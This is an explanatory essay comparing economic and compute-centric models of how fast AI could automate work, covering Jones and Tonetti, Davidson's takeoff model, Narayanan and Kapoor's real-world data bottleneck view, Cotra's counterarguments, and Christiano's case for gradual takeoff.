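- σ must be below 1. At σ = 1, growth can explode once machines do a large enough share of the tasks, without doing all of them. Above 1, it can explode without any further automation.
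- Machines must never take over the last task. If they did all the work of producing goods, and technology kept improving, the growth rate would itself grow exponentially. If they did all research, and φ were above 0, output would become infinite at a finite date.
- Automation must not outrun investment. If it is fast enough, machines account for nearly all income in the end, and growth behaves as it would under full automation.
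- Automation must be the only form of technical progress, or other improvements must offset its effects in just the right way. In a second simulation, machines also get better by 2 per cent a year while automation keeps their share of income constant, and growth accelerates.
- For research, φ must be below 1, so that ideas become harder to find unless research effort grows.

These are demanding conditions, and Aghion and colleagues present steady growth as one possibility among several. They also assume a rate of automation because they judge that too little is known to derive one. This assumption matters most for the question of a speed limit, because it means the model does not cap the growth rate. Automating 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1 per cent would double the growth that comes from automation.

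### Jones and Tonetti's estimates from past automation

To find out how fast automation has actually gone, Jones and Tonetti studied growth in US total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and machines do not explain. They split it as follows:

productivity growth = baseline + machines' share of income × (yearly improvement of machines − yearly improvement of people)

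The baseline is how fast people improve at their tasks, plus anything else that raises productivity. Productivity in private business grew by 1.2 per cent a year from 1950 to 2023, and the baseline was at most −0.1 per cent a year. Machines therefore accounted for essentially all the growth, and they improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

Automating a task brings no immediate gain, because a firm switches when a machine becomes just as cheap as a worker. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does. But better machines help less and less if they keep doing the same tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, but their machines had still improved as fast as they did, at least 87 per cent of productivity growth would have been lost. On this estimate, past growth came mostly from moving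 on to the next bottleneck.

These figures depend on the assumption that the tasks firms automate next use, on average, at least as much labour as the typical task people still do. This assumption is based on Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that what is hard for people is often easy for machines, and the reverse. Arithmetic takes people a lot of effort but was among the first things to be automated, while walking and seeing come easily to people but remain hard to build into machines.

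A weaker part of the estimate is the share of tasks that firms had automated by each date. Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated them over the decades. They call this a "heroic measurement". The results imply that private business automated about 1.7 per cent of its remaining tasks each year. If the true rate was half that, the lower bound on machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the evidence that machines drove growth mostly disappears.

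### The simulations

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the model forward. Part of output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. The simulations assume that people are equally productive at every task, so tasks are automated in order of how well machines do them, from best to worst. The estimated automated share of tasks, which rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, is used to help set how quickly the remaining tasks get harder.

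They ran the model with two sets of numbers. In one, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The table shows what happens if people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it.

| | AI continues past patterns | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
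| Machines' yearly improvement over people's | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Eventual outcome | very slow rise towards 19% a year | infinite income before 2060 |

In the slower scenario, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than it would have been with constant growth. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which machines eventually do everything, and another in which 3 per cent of tasks always need people. Growth explodes in the first and falls to a low rate in the second, but the paths look the same for 75 years, so an observer could not tell from decades of smooth data which future lay ahead.

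In the fastest scenario, income explodes after about 40 years, compared with about 23 years in a simplified version of the equations with a single growing quantity. Jones and Tonetti attribute the slowness to weak links, since income cannot become infinite until machines have taken over nearly all the tasks that hold it back. The scenario is better read as a thought experiment than as a forecast, because it starts from an economy growing twice as fast as the real one.

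Whether growth explodes depends on the strength of the feedback, Φ. If the resources going into research grow by 1 per cent, Φ is the percentage by which income per person eventually rises. When Φ is above 1, each round of growth sets off a larger one. Φ is 0.95 in the slower scenario and 2.06 in the faster one. Because 0.95 is so close to 1, the slower scenario's long-run result is fragile. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti's slides for the same project, *Past Automation and Future AI*, used a σ of 0.5 instead of 0.3. That raised Φ to 1.40, so growth exploded in the baseline too, but only after more than a century. The change made little difference over the next few decades, with income reaching 19 per cent above trend by 2060 instead of 13.

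The pace of automation makes a much larger difference, and Peter McCluskey objects to the pace Jones and Tonetti assume on the blog Bayesian Investor. They suggest that some tasks will need people for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. McCluskey expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires. In the version of the paper he discusses, growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in the fastest scenario. He expects at least 30 per cent, and thinks the same model would produce it if general-purpose robots arrived that early.

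McCluskey argues that AI broke the historical pattern about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this change, so the criticism of projecting the old rate forward is fair. The evidence for the new rate is weaker, because it comes mainly from METR's time horizons, which cover software and similar work. McCluskey asserts that the trend extends to physical tasks and cites progress in robot dexterity, but a trend in programming is poor evidence about physical work such as that in kindergartens.

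McCluskey also claims that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck. This goes too far, since McCluskey expects energy and similar limits to take over, and a scarce input holds back output whether or not it is human. But the change of bottleneck does affect how quickly the scarce input can grow. Machines can help build power stations, so an energy shortage can ease as the economy expands, whereas a shortage of people cannot ease in the same way.

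### Davidson's compute-centric model

Jones and Tonetti take the pace of automation from economic history, whereas Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took it from AI's capability curve. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), he asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year. There must also be enough chips to run as many copies as the work requires.

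The model gives each task an effective-compute requirement. An AI can do the task once the effective compute used to train it passes that level. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do 20 per cent of tasks would need 10³² calculations using the algorithms of 2020, and AI able to do all of them 10³⁶. In between, tasks fall in order as effective compute rises, like parts of a landscape disappearing under a rising tide. The time this takes depends on the size of the gap, here a factor of 10,000, and on how fast effective compute grows:

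effective compute = efficiency of algorithms × calculations per dollar × dollars spent on training

As AI takes over tasks, it can speed up improvements in algorithms and chips, and it can raise economic output faster, which pays for larger training runs. The weak-link formula determines how much AI helps. If AI can do a share x of research tasks, research speeds up by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x), because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. With unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, the factor rises to 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half the tasks therefore makes research between 2 and 8 times faster. The cube follows from Davidson's choice of σ, which is two-thirds, and from people moving to the unautomated tasks. Davidson also includes limits that no amount of AI labour can remove, such as machinery in chip research and experiment compute in software research.

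Even the smaller of the two factors shortens takeoff a good deal. Suppose that the automated share, x, would rise at an even pace without AI's help, and that AI speeds up research by a factor of 1/(1 − x). Going from 20 to 100 per cent then takes 40 per cent of the original time, a speed-up of 2.5 times, which is close to what Davidson found in the full simulations. The overall speed-up is much smaller than the speed-ups near the end because most of the time passes while people still do much of the work.

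| Davidson's estimate | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Rough calculation with human investment only | 8 |
| Full model with human investment only | 12 |
| Full model with AI helping, best-guess inputs | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 2.9 |

In those simulations, there is a 10 per cent chance that takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years and a 10 per cent chance that it lasts more than 12.5 years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary of the same model, reports a slightly longer median of 3.6 years. Davidson used his judgement to adjust for what the model leaves out, keeping a median of 3 years but widening the range to 0.3 to 20 years.

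The most influential assumption is how much effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task, followed by the gap between that amount and the amount needed for AI that can do 20 per cent of them. The first limits the second, because the gap cannot be larger than the distance from today's AI to full automation. When Davidson lowered the median requirement for full automation from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ calculations, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 to 1.7 years. If the gap were a factor of 100 instead of 10,000, developers could cross it in two or three years even without help from AI. In a separate post on the Alignment Forum, Davidson found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years without raising the requirement to 10³⁸ or more.

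In Davidson's model, the time from partial to full automation depends mostly on how much harder the last tasks are to automate than the first. How strongly unautomated tasks hold back research is only the sixth most influential assumption, behind others such as the returns to software research and the difficulty of dividing research among many workers. The evidence on the difficulty gap is weak. Comparing human and animal brains suggests a factor of about 100, while comparing successive language models suggests about 100,000.

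The model assumes that capability rises continuously with effective compute, so it cannot be used to test whether progress will be smooth. Davidson manually added a roughly 6 per cent chance of a large discontinuity near human level, worth more than ten years of earlier progress. The model does show that continuous progress can be very fast. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps but is too steep to ski down.

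### How Davidson's inputs look now

Davidson's forecast dates from early 2023, and several of its inputs now look too cautious. One is the date when the world "wakes up" to AI's economic potential and sharply increases spending. According to Alexander, Davidson expected this around 2034, which Alexander already thought far too late in June 2023. Spending has since grown rapidly.

Davidson also deliberately assumed slow algorithmic progress, with efficiency doubling every two and a half years. The estimates given earlier imply a doubling every eight months or less. At the illustrative recent pace used earlier, effective compute grows by 1.08 powers of ten a year, whereas Davidson expected about 0.7 just after the wake-up, falling to 0.4. Developers would then cross a 10,000-fold gap in less than four years without any speed-up from AI, about half as long as in Davidson's rough calculation.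 They could not sustain that pace for long if spending on chips slowed.

Davidson also assumed that developers could make up for a smaller training run by giving an AI more time to think, and reasoning models have since made this common practice. Davidson estimated that the extra thinking time could cut the training needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

The requirement for full automation is still a guess. The largest training run that Davidson counted used about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Nearly four years of growth at the recent pace would bring effective compute to roughly 10²⁹, about a thousandth of the level Davidson associated with automating 20 per cent of tasks. If that guess is right, the takeoff whose length Davidson forecast has not begun, and at the same pace it would begin around 2030. Takeoff may already be under way if the guess is too high.

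### Why the models give such different speeds

All these models use a weak-link formula in which machines gradually take over tasks, and Davidson's draws directly on the work of Aghion and colleagues. In Davidson's model and in Jones and Tonetti's, automation also feeds back into research. Progress is smooth in all the models partly because each task is a tiny part of the whole. If one discovery let AI take over a large share of tasks at once, the same formula would produce a jump.

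Most of the difference in speed between Jones and Tonetti's results and Davidson's comes from how quickly tasks are automated. At the 1.7 per cent a year that Jones and Tonetti estimate for private business, going from 20 to 80 per cent automated would take about 80 years. At the computer industry's 4.2 per cent, it would take about 33. Davidson's median for going from 20 to 100 per cent is under three years. The estimates cover different tasks, and the rates rise over time in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, but the gap is still far larger than their different values of σ could produce. If half of all tasks were automated without limit and people moved to the rest, output would rise by a factor of 2.7 at Jones and Tonetti's σ and 8 at Davidson's.

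The models also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti simulate actual output, including physical work, while Davidson asks what AI could do if organisations chose to use it. Davidson guesses that if capability took about three years to take off, AI would take roughly ten years to go from doing 20 per cent of economic tasks in practice to doing more than 95 per cent, provided that developers keep AI's behaviour under control. Factories and equipment would also limit output, and Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that even infinite cognitive labour would raise world output only about fourfold until machinery or technology improved. AI could therefore become able to do all cognitive work within a few years while economic growth rose much more slowly, so slow growth would not by itself show that AI capability had hit a limit.

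Progress in capability itself depends on what the remaining tasks require. In Davidson's model, AI can eventually perform every cognitive task given enough computing power and good enough algorithms, and data are not a separate input. Davidson acknowledges that takeoff would be slower if developers also needed data or training environments that took a long time to build, and faster if they could produce these quickly.

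## The view that learning from the real world sets the pace

Davidson's model leaves out data, but Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think that gathering it can be the slowest part of building useful AI. They argue that AI must learn many important tasks by doing them in real organisations, where mistakes can be expensive or deadly and AI can gain experience only as fast as events happen; more chips cannot make a drug trial finish sooner, for example.

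### The argument for a speed limit

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, sets out this view. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but took decades to do so. The essay contrasts two systems that improved through similar feedback loops. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and was better than any human within hours. With self-driving cars, better software lets the cars drive in harder conditions, which produces more realistic data, which in turn improves the software. That loop took more than two decades because a car's mistakes can kill people, so developers could expand each round of driving only a little beyond the last.

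Mistakes can slow learning even when nobody's life is at risk. Users will not let an AI agent learn to book flights by trial and error, because the wrong bookings would cost them too much. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably the "capability-reliability gap". They also point out that organisations leave much of their knowledge unwritten. An AI would have to learn it on the job, perhaps separately in each organisation, and privacy rules may stop organisations from pooling what it learns. It would probably need experiments on people to go beyond existing human knowledge in fields such as medicine or economic policy, and societies rightly restrict such experiments.

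One of their examples is a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so the tool was partly detecting cases that doctors had already diagnosed. The failure is good evidence that developers need to test such tools in hospitals, but weaker evidence of a lasting limit on the pace of AI progress, since a more careful developer might have found the error in the existing records.

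### Building a capability and adopting it

The thesis combines limits on building AI that can do a task with limits on how quickly people adopt it. Narayanan's lecture slides divide the process into four stages, the first two about building and the last two about adoption.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop methods, such as large language models | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
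| Innovation | Developers turn methods into products, such as an AI code editor | Products must become reliable, and the last part of the work is the hardest |
| Early adoption | Individuals begin to use the products | People take time to learn, and unsafe uses need caution |
| Adaptation | Organisations reorganise around the technology | Management, laws and social norms change slowly |

Much of the essay's evidence concerns adoption. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. An article from the publisher O'Reilly gives another example of available capabilities that most users left unused. About a year after reasoning models appeared, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7 per cent of its paying users used them on a given day.

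But some adoption barriers fall quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that use of reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to use one. Users no longer had to learn which model to pick. Reorganising a hospital or changing a law takes much longer and can't be done through a product update.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that sudden improvements in AI methods are certainly possible. They expect these to reach the economy gradually, because developers must still build applications and people must still adopt them. They write that their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", and they do not infer from slow adoption that the capability curve has a ceiling. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to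 keep improving quickly and describe human and organisational change as the main bottleneck.

The claim about reliability is the part of the thesis that implies a possible limit on capability itself. If AI can become reliable at a job only by doing it in the world, then no amount of work inside an AI company will produce AI that can do every job. In the guide, the two apply this to recursive self-improvement. They do not expect it to lead to superintelligence, because improving an AI's design would not remove bottlenecks outside the AI.

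### Could skills transfer from simulation?

Cotra questioned this claim in a conversation with Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). She suggested that an AI might learn general skills from games, code and simulations, where it can practise easily, and then need little experience of each real job. Narayanan agreed that this would count against the speed limit if it worked. He expects AI to learn to handle unusual cases without programmers having to code for each one, but thinks this learning will often have to happen inside real organisations.

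A simple calculation shows how much depends on transfer. The time needed to gather experience is roughly

number of real-world examples needed / number of examples available per day

Cotra imagined that ten million practice runs in video games might cut the number of real-world examples an AI needs to become a lawyer or machine-learning engineer from 10 million to 10,000. If organisations supplied 1,000 examples a day, collecting them would take 10 days instead of 27 years. But the wait also depends on how long each example takes to produce. An AI that needs to see how year-long legal cases turn out must wait at least a year, however few cases it needs.

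Cotra also suspects that AI systems do not have to learn reliability separately for each job. They might be unreliable mainly because they are poor at noticing their own errors and at learning from little data. If developers brought those two abilities to human level, reliability could improve across many jobs without a long effort on each. Narayanan conceded that the reliability gap does not logically have to close slowly, although he thinks it probably will.

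Narayanan said that the most convincing evidence against him would be a real-world skill that developers had produced entirely or mostly in a lab, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. Cotra proposed three other results, and he agreed that each would shift his views considerably:

- A small team builds an agent that shops or plans a wedding reliably, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell.
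- By 2025 or 2026, a general personal assistant can send emails and book flights well enough, without special setup, that people want to use it.
- Records from inside AI companies show staff deferring to AI across broad areas, including leading teams and spending significant sums.

These tests are useful because they measure whether AI systems work dependably, which a high benchmark score does not establish. They are also hard to apply, because AI companies rarely disclose their training data and outsiders often cannot tell whether a skill came from simulation or from recordings of people doing the job. Testing a personal agent requires a record of how often it handles payments correctly, as well as a demonstration that it can make one.

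Cotra had looked for a good test of learning from few examples but found none, partly because it is hard to rule out that a model has already learned the answer. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the AI must work out, comes closer to what she wanted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 per cent on it. This is strong evidence that AI can learn new games, but the games are still simulations in which mistakes have no real consequences. It is disputed whether this ability extends to open-ended work.

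Kapoor and colleagues report less success on that step. They asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They see a growing gap between tasks whose results a program can check and tasks that require judgement. Their test shows a weakness in the models they used, but not how much real-world experience the models would need to overcome it. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

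### Narayanan's reasons for expecting continuity

Cotra asked why progress should be continuous enough to give plenty of warning. Narayanan gave three reasons. He thinks continuity is the default. He also thinks researchers and governments can help make progress continuous, for example by measuring dangerous abilities before they become severe. Finally, he argued that policymakers would be in a very bad position if they couldn't assume continuity, because the case for costly precautions would have the same structure as a warning that aliens might land tomorrow.

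Only the first reason is a prediction about how AI will develop if left alone. The second depends on people measuring continuously, which can make a change less surprising without making it smaller. The third gives policymakers a reason to look for observable warning signs, but the difficulty of making policy for sudden jumps isn't evidence about whether they will happen.

The first reason in turn depends on the speed limit. Cotra worried that companies might use AI mainly to speed up their own research and release only enough products to satisfy investors. The public could then see a sudden change even if progress inside the company was continuous. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believes much of the learning has to happen through deployment. If skills transfer well from simulations and internal work, the need to deploy would no longer prevent such a sudden change.

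The two also disagreed about which event matters. Replacing the last human worker would take a long time because it depends on the most cautious hospitals, courts and regulators. Cotra was more concerned about the first explosive consequences. These could come from the least cautious people, including criminals who ignore regulation, and gradual adoption across the economy would give little protection against these consequences. Narayanan accepted that serious risks could come long before full automation, but pointed out that some, such as engineered pandemics, are serious even without AI.

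Cotra proposed that AI companies disclose how much they rely on AI internally, and Narayanan strongly supported the idea. In 2025 he predicted a gradual impact on the rest of the world whatever happened inside AI companies, but he has since made his position more conditional. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He still doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work. In a Substack note, he explains that even if AI could do every task that people can specify, people would still do the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to specify.

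### From automated AI research to expertise in other fields

The economist Karthik Tadepalli applies a similar distinction to forecasts of superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Its model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to that system as one more milestone in AI research. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people who expect superintelligence later dispute this step, because an excellent AI researcher might still lack data from other fields. METR's assessment of Anthropic measured only AI research, so it cannot settle the dispute. Tadepalli finds this data bottleneck plausible but has not studied it closely. Separately, he doubts the size of the measured speed-up.

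The most detailed reply is Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which distinguishes a trained model from the method used to train it. A model trained on chess is poor at Go, but the AlphaZero training method works for both. The transformer, developed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. People can learn physics and medicine even though their brains didn't evolve for either. An AI that excelled at AI research might therefore invent a method that lets models learn as efficiently as people do, and developers could then apply it to jobs the AI had never seen. They could also improve the method by testing it on a few real jobs, whereas human brains evolved without any such testing.

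The new system would still need data about each job, but Forethought expects collecting it could be quick. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. The main uncertainty is whether companies would share the data, since many depend on knowledge their competitors lack. They might share it if the resulting AI worked only for them. Forethought guesses that AI could learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software-only intelligence explosion.

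That forecast assumes the explosion has already produced an efficient way to learn. Forethought accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the initial automation of AI research. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, thinks it will. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he argues that AI research includes skills that take real experience to learn, such as choosing promising experiments and running enormous computing clusters. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC recorded their work, developers would need months of recordings, fail on their first attempt, and have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Reed expects such delays to lengthen takeoff by several years.

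Forethought also identifies delays that would arise during the explosion. AI now learns from the work of human experts, but once it surpasses them it will have to make better training material itself. It will also invent methods that no human textbook covers. Forethought argues that these problems make every round of improvement harder by about the same proportion, so progress still accelerates. For example, if successive rounds would have taken 12, 6, 3 months and so on, the total would have approached 24 months. If each round takes 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 9, 4.5 months and so on, and the total approaches 36 months.

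The result is different if each round also needs a fixed amount of time in the real world. Adding three months to every round gives 15, 9 and 6 months, and no later round can take less than three. Progress speeds up by as much as fivefold, then stops accelerating. A real-world delay can therefore prevent an explosion while still allowing AI to improve much faster than its past curve. Forethought expects AI to avoid this delay during the explosion because AI research happens largely on computers, where the AI can test its own work. Reed's chipmaking examples give reason to doubt that this holds for the whole process.

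### Physical technology as a test

Cotra proposes a useful measure for work outside computers, which is how many years' worth of progress physical technology makes in a calendar year. One year's worth is the average annual progress over the past 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. If real-world experiments set the pace, the measure should stay fairly close to one even after AI takes over scientists' intellectual work.

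However, an early reading near one would not confirm the speed limit, because on Cotra's fast view, physical technology improves little until AI has finished improving its own software. On the slow view, automation of the supply chain should have visible effects before AI can do all of a scientist's intellectual work. The yardstick becomes most useful for distinguishing the speed limit from a fast takeoff only after AI has automated research, so any warning would come late.

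### Waymo's record

Self-driving remains the strongest case for a real-world limit on how fast a capability can be built. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, which would take one person more than 27,000 years at 10,000 miles a year. In Waymo's analysis of those miles, the cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026).

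The cars still mishandled unusual situations. Several entered a construction closure on a freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November 2026, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

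The mistakes at the closure reflect limited capability and California's ban limits adoption, but neither shows that every future system will need as much data as Waymo's. Transformer notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, so learning can be far more efficient, at least for someone who already understands roads, people and police officers.

A system that learned better would still have to be checked for rare failures. To show with 95 per cent confidence that dangerous failures happen no more than once per 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without one, assuming failures are independent. This is true however the system learned to drive. Realistic simulations could reduce the driving needed, but only if developers had good evidence that they reproduced rare events correctly. Waymo's record is therefore stronger evidence of a limit on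 proving reliability than of a limit on learning.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, about twice as high as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

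This counts against a strong version of the speed limit. If AI had to learn each kind of professional work through years of deployment, its success rate should not have risen as quickly as it did, more than sixteenfold in 13 months. The skills may have come from games or code, or from the examples of expert work that AI companies buy. Transformer reports that these companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year. Either explanation implies that developers overcame much of the data problem for these projects within about a year.

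The index tests only part of Narayanan's claim. The agents receive a written brief and produce work that people can inspect, so a failed attempt does the client no harm. An employee must also learn what colleagues expect and avoid expensive mistakes. AI has advanced much further on work that is fully specified in advance than on work that depends on knowing an organisation, as Hong's tests on Epoch AI's office tasks also suggest.

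### Protein design

Protein design tests whether general-purpose models' skills transfer to a field where experiments determine whether an answer is right. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), general-purpose models used reasoning and code to design new proteins, and laboratory tests found evidence that some attached to each of five target molecules. According to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技, GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' shapes, while specialised biology models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19 per cent.

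A second round started from antibodies that already worked. The models redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new sequences (70 per cent) bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies, 179 (66 per cent) still bound. Success rates were much higher when nature or earlier researchers had already solved part of the problem.

Anthropic's models had a higher success rate on new proteins when they ran specialised design software themselves. The testing company Adaptyv Bio found that 354 of 1,320 designs (26.8 per cent) bound to their targets, with at least one success on 14 of 15 targets. Rates varied widely between targets, so the overall figure does not show that Anthropic's models are better designers than OpenAI's. Both results support transfer, since general-purpose models did useful work in biology. But both also depended on specialised models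 trained on earlier laboratory measurements, and most of the new designs failed in ways the AI had not predicted.

Automation can make laboratories faster. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes an automated laboratory, built with Ginkgo Bioworks, in which AI proposed experiments, ran them and learned from the results. The system cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 per cent. Such automation increases the number of examples available each day, so it also raises the limit on how fast AI can learn from the real world.

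Clinical trials are harder to speed up, because researchers must wait to see how a drug affects people. If design took one year of a ten-year drug programme, AI that designed drugs instantly would still leave nine years. The same weak-link arithmetic applies to factories. Kapoor and colleagues propose asking whether computer simulations and different regulation could shorten the testing.

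## Why gains might come gradually, and what past technologies show

Slow real-world experiments limit how fast AI can improve, but a slowly rising curve can still contain jumps. The best-known argument against jumps comes from *Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay passage by passage.

### Christiano's argument

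Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that this slightly worse AI would transform the world almost as much, with nearly the same effect on economic growth and military power. The extremely capable AI would therefore arrive in a world that weaker systems had already changed.

The first step is hard to dispute, so the argument depends on the second. One objection is that a half-finished word processor is nearly useless, and a nearly finished AI might be too. Christiano answers that features of a technology often change abruptly when nobody is trying to improve them, but he expects AI's usefulness to rise steadily because developers put so much effort into improving it. He gives the same answer to the comparison with human evolution, which was not selecting for the ability to do science. Competition also gives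 developers a reason to sell a weaker version before a rival finishes a stronger one.

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, adds an economic reason to expect gradual gains. Suppose existing guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500. Manufacturers would accept almost a hundred times the cost to pass that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but the first guns to pass the mark would be so expensive that buyers got little more for their money. Likewise, AI developers will spend the most on easing whichever bottleneck holds them back most, and will start spending before they have a complete solution. This smooths progress only if they know where the large gains are, because nobody will spend money to reach a threshold they haven't noticed.

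Christiano predicts a gradual takeoff, by which he means that world economic output will double over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, about six times the recent rate of roughly 3 per cent. Even this "slow" takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards, a possibility Davidson's model also allows. The forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* recommends the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

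World output is also an imperfect measure of whether AI itself advances smoothly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. Suppose AI's part begins at 1 per cent of output and quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent a year. Output rises by 79 per cent over the four years that end in year three, then by 113 per cent in the following year alone. This economy fails Christiano's test even though AI's part grew at a constant rate. Conversely, slow adoption could hide a jump in AI itself.

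### How breakthroughs add up to a smooth curve

Even if each discovery is sudden, many of them together can produce smooth progress. If a field makes 100 independent advances of equal size in an average year, chance alone will typically move the yearly total up or down by about 10 per cent. With four advances a year, the typical variation is 50 per cent. Progress can still be uneven in a field with many discoveries if a few of them contribute far more than the rest.

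New methods also tend to start out worse than the ones they replace. MOSFETs, the transistors that allowed chips to shrink so far, were worse than an older type for their first years. Suppose an established method scores 100 on some measure and gains 2 points a year, while a new one scores 40 and gains 12. The new method catches up after six years, when both score 112. The best score never jumps, but from then on it rises six times as fast. A smooth transition between methods is therefore not evidence of a limit on the rate of progress.

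Finally, progress may be gradual because it takes work to turn an idea into performance. In 1986, physicists discovered a superconductor, a material that conducts electricity without resistance, in a class of ceramics where theory had given them little reason to look. It worked at about 30 degrees above absolute zero, not far above the earlier trend. The large gains came from related materials, which had raised the record to about 125 degrees by 1988. This follow-up work took only two years, so the curve still looks abrupt. Such work smooths progress more the longer it takes, so AI that could do it quickly would weaken this reason to expect a smooth curve.

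### The quantization model

Language models are a more exact example of a smooth total made of abrupt parts. A model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Average loss falls along a power law as models grow, so each doubling in size removes the same fraction of the loss above a fixed floor. Yet particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for both.

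They assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, or quanta, such as recalling a fact or continuing a sequence of numbers. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most often used skills first. The share of text on which the kth skill helps is proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. Adding up the skills that a model has not yet learned gives

loss above the floor ∝ n^−α

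where n is the number it has learned. If every skill takes up the same amount of room in the model, n is proportional to the model's size, so loss falls as a power law in size. Each new skill removes only about α/n of the remaining loss. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083 in a family of open language models called Pythia. With that value, a model that knows 1,000 skills would remove less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of its remaining loss by learning one more. Doubling the number of skills would remove about 6 per cent.

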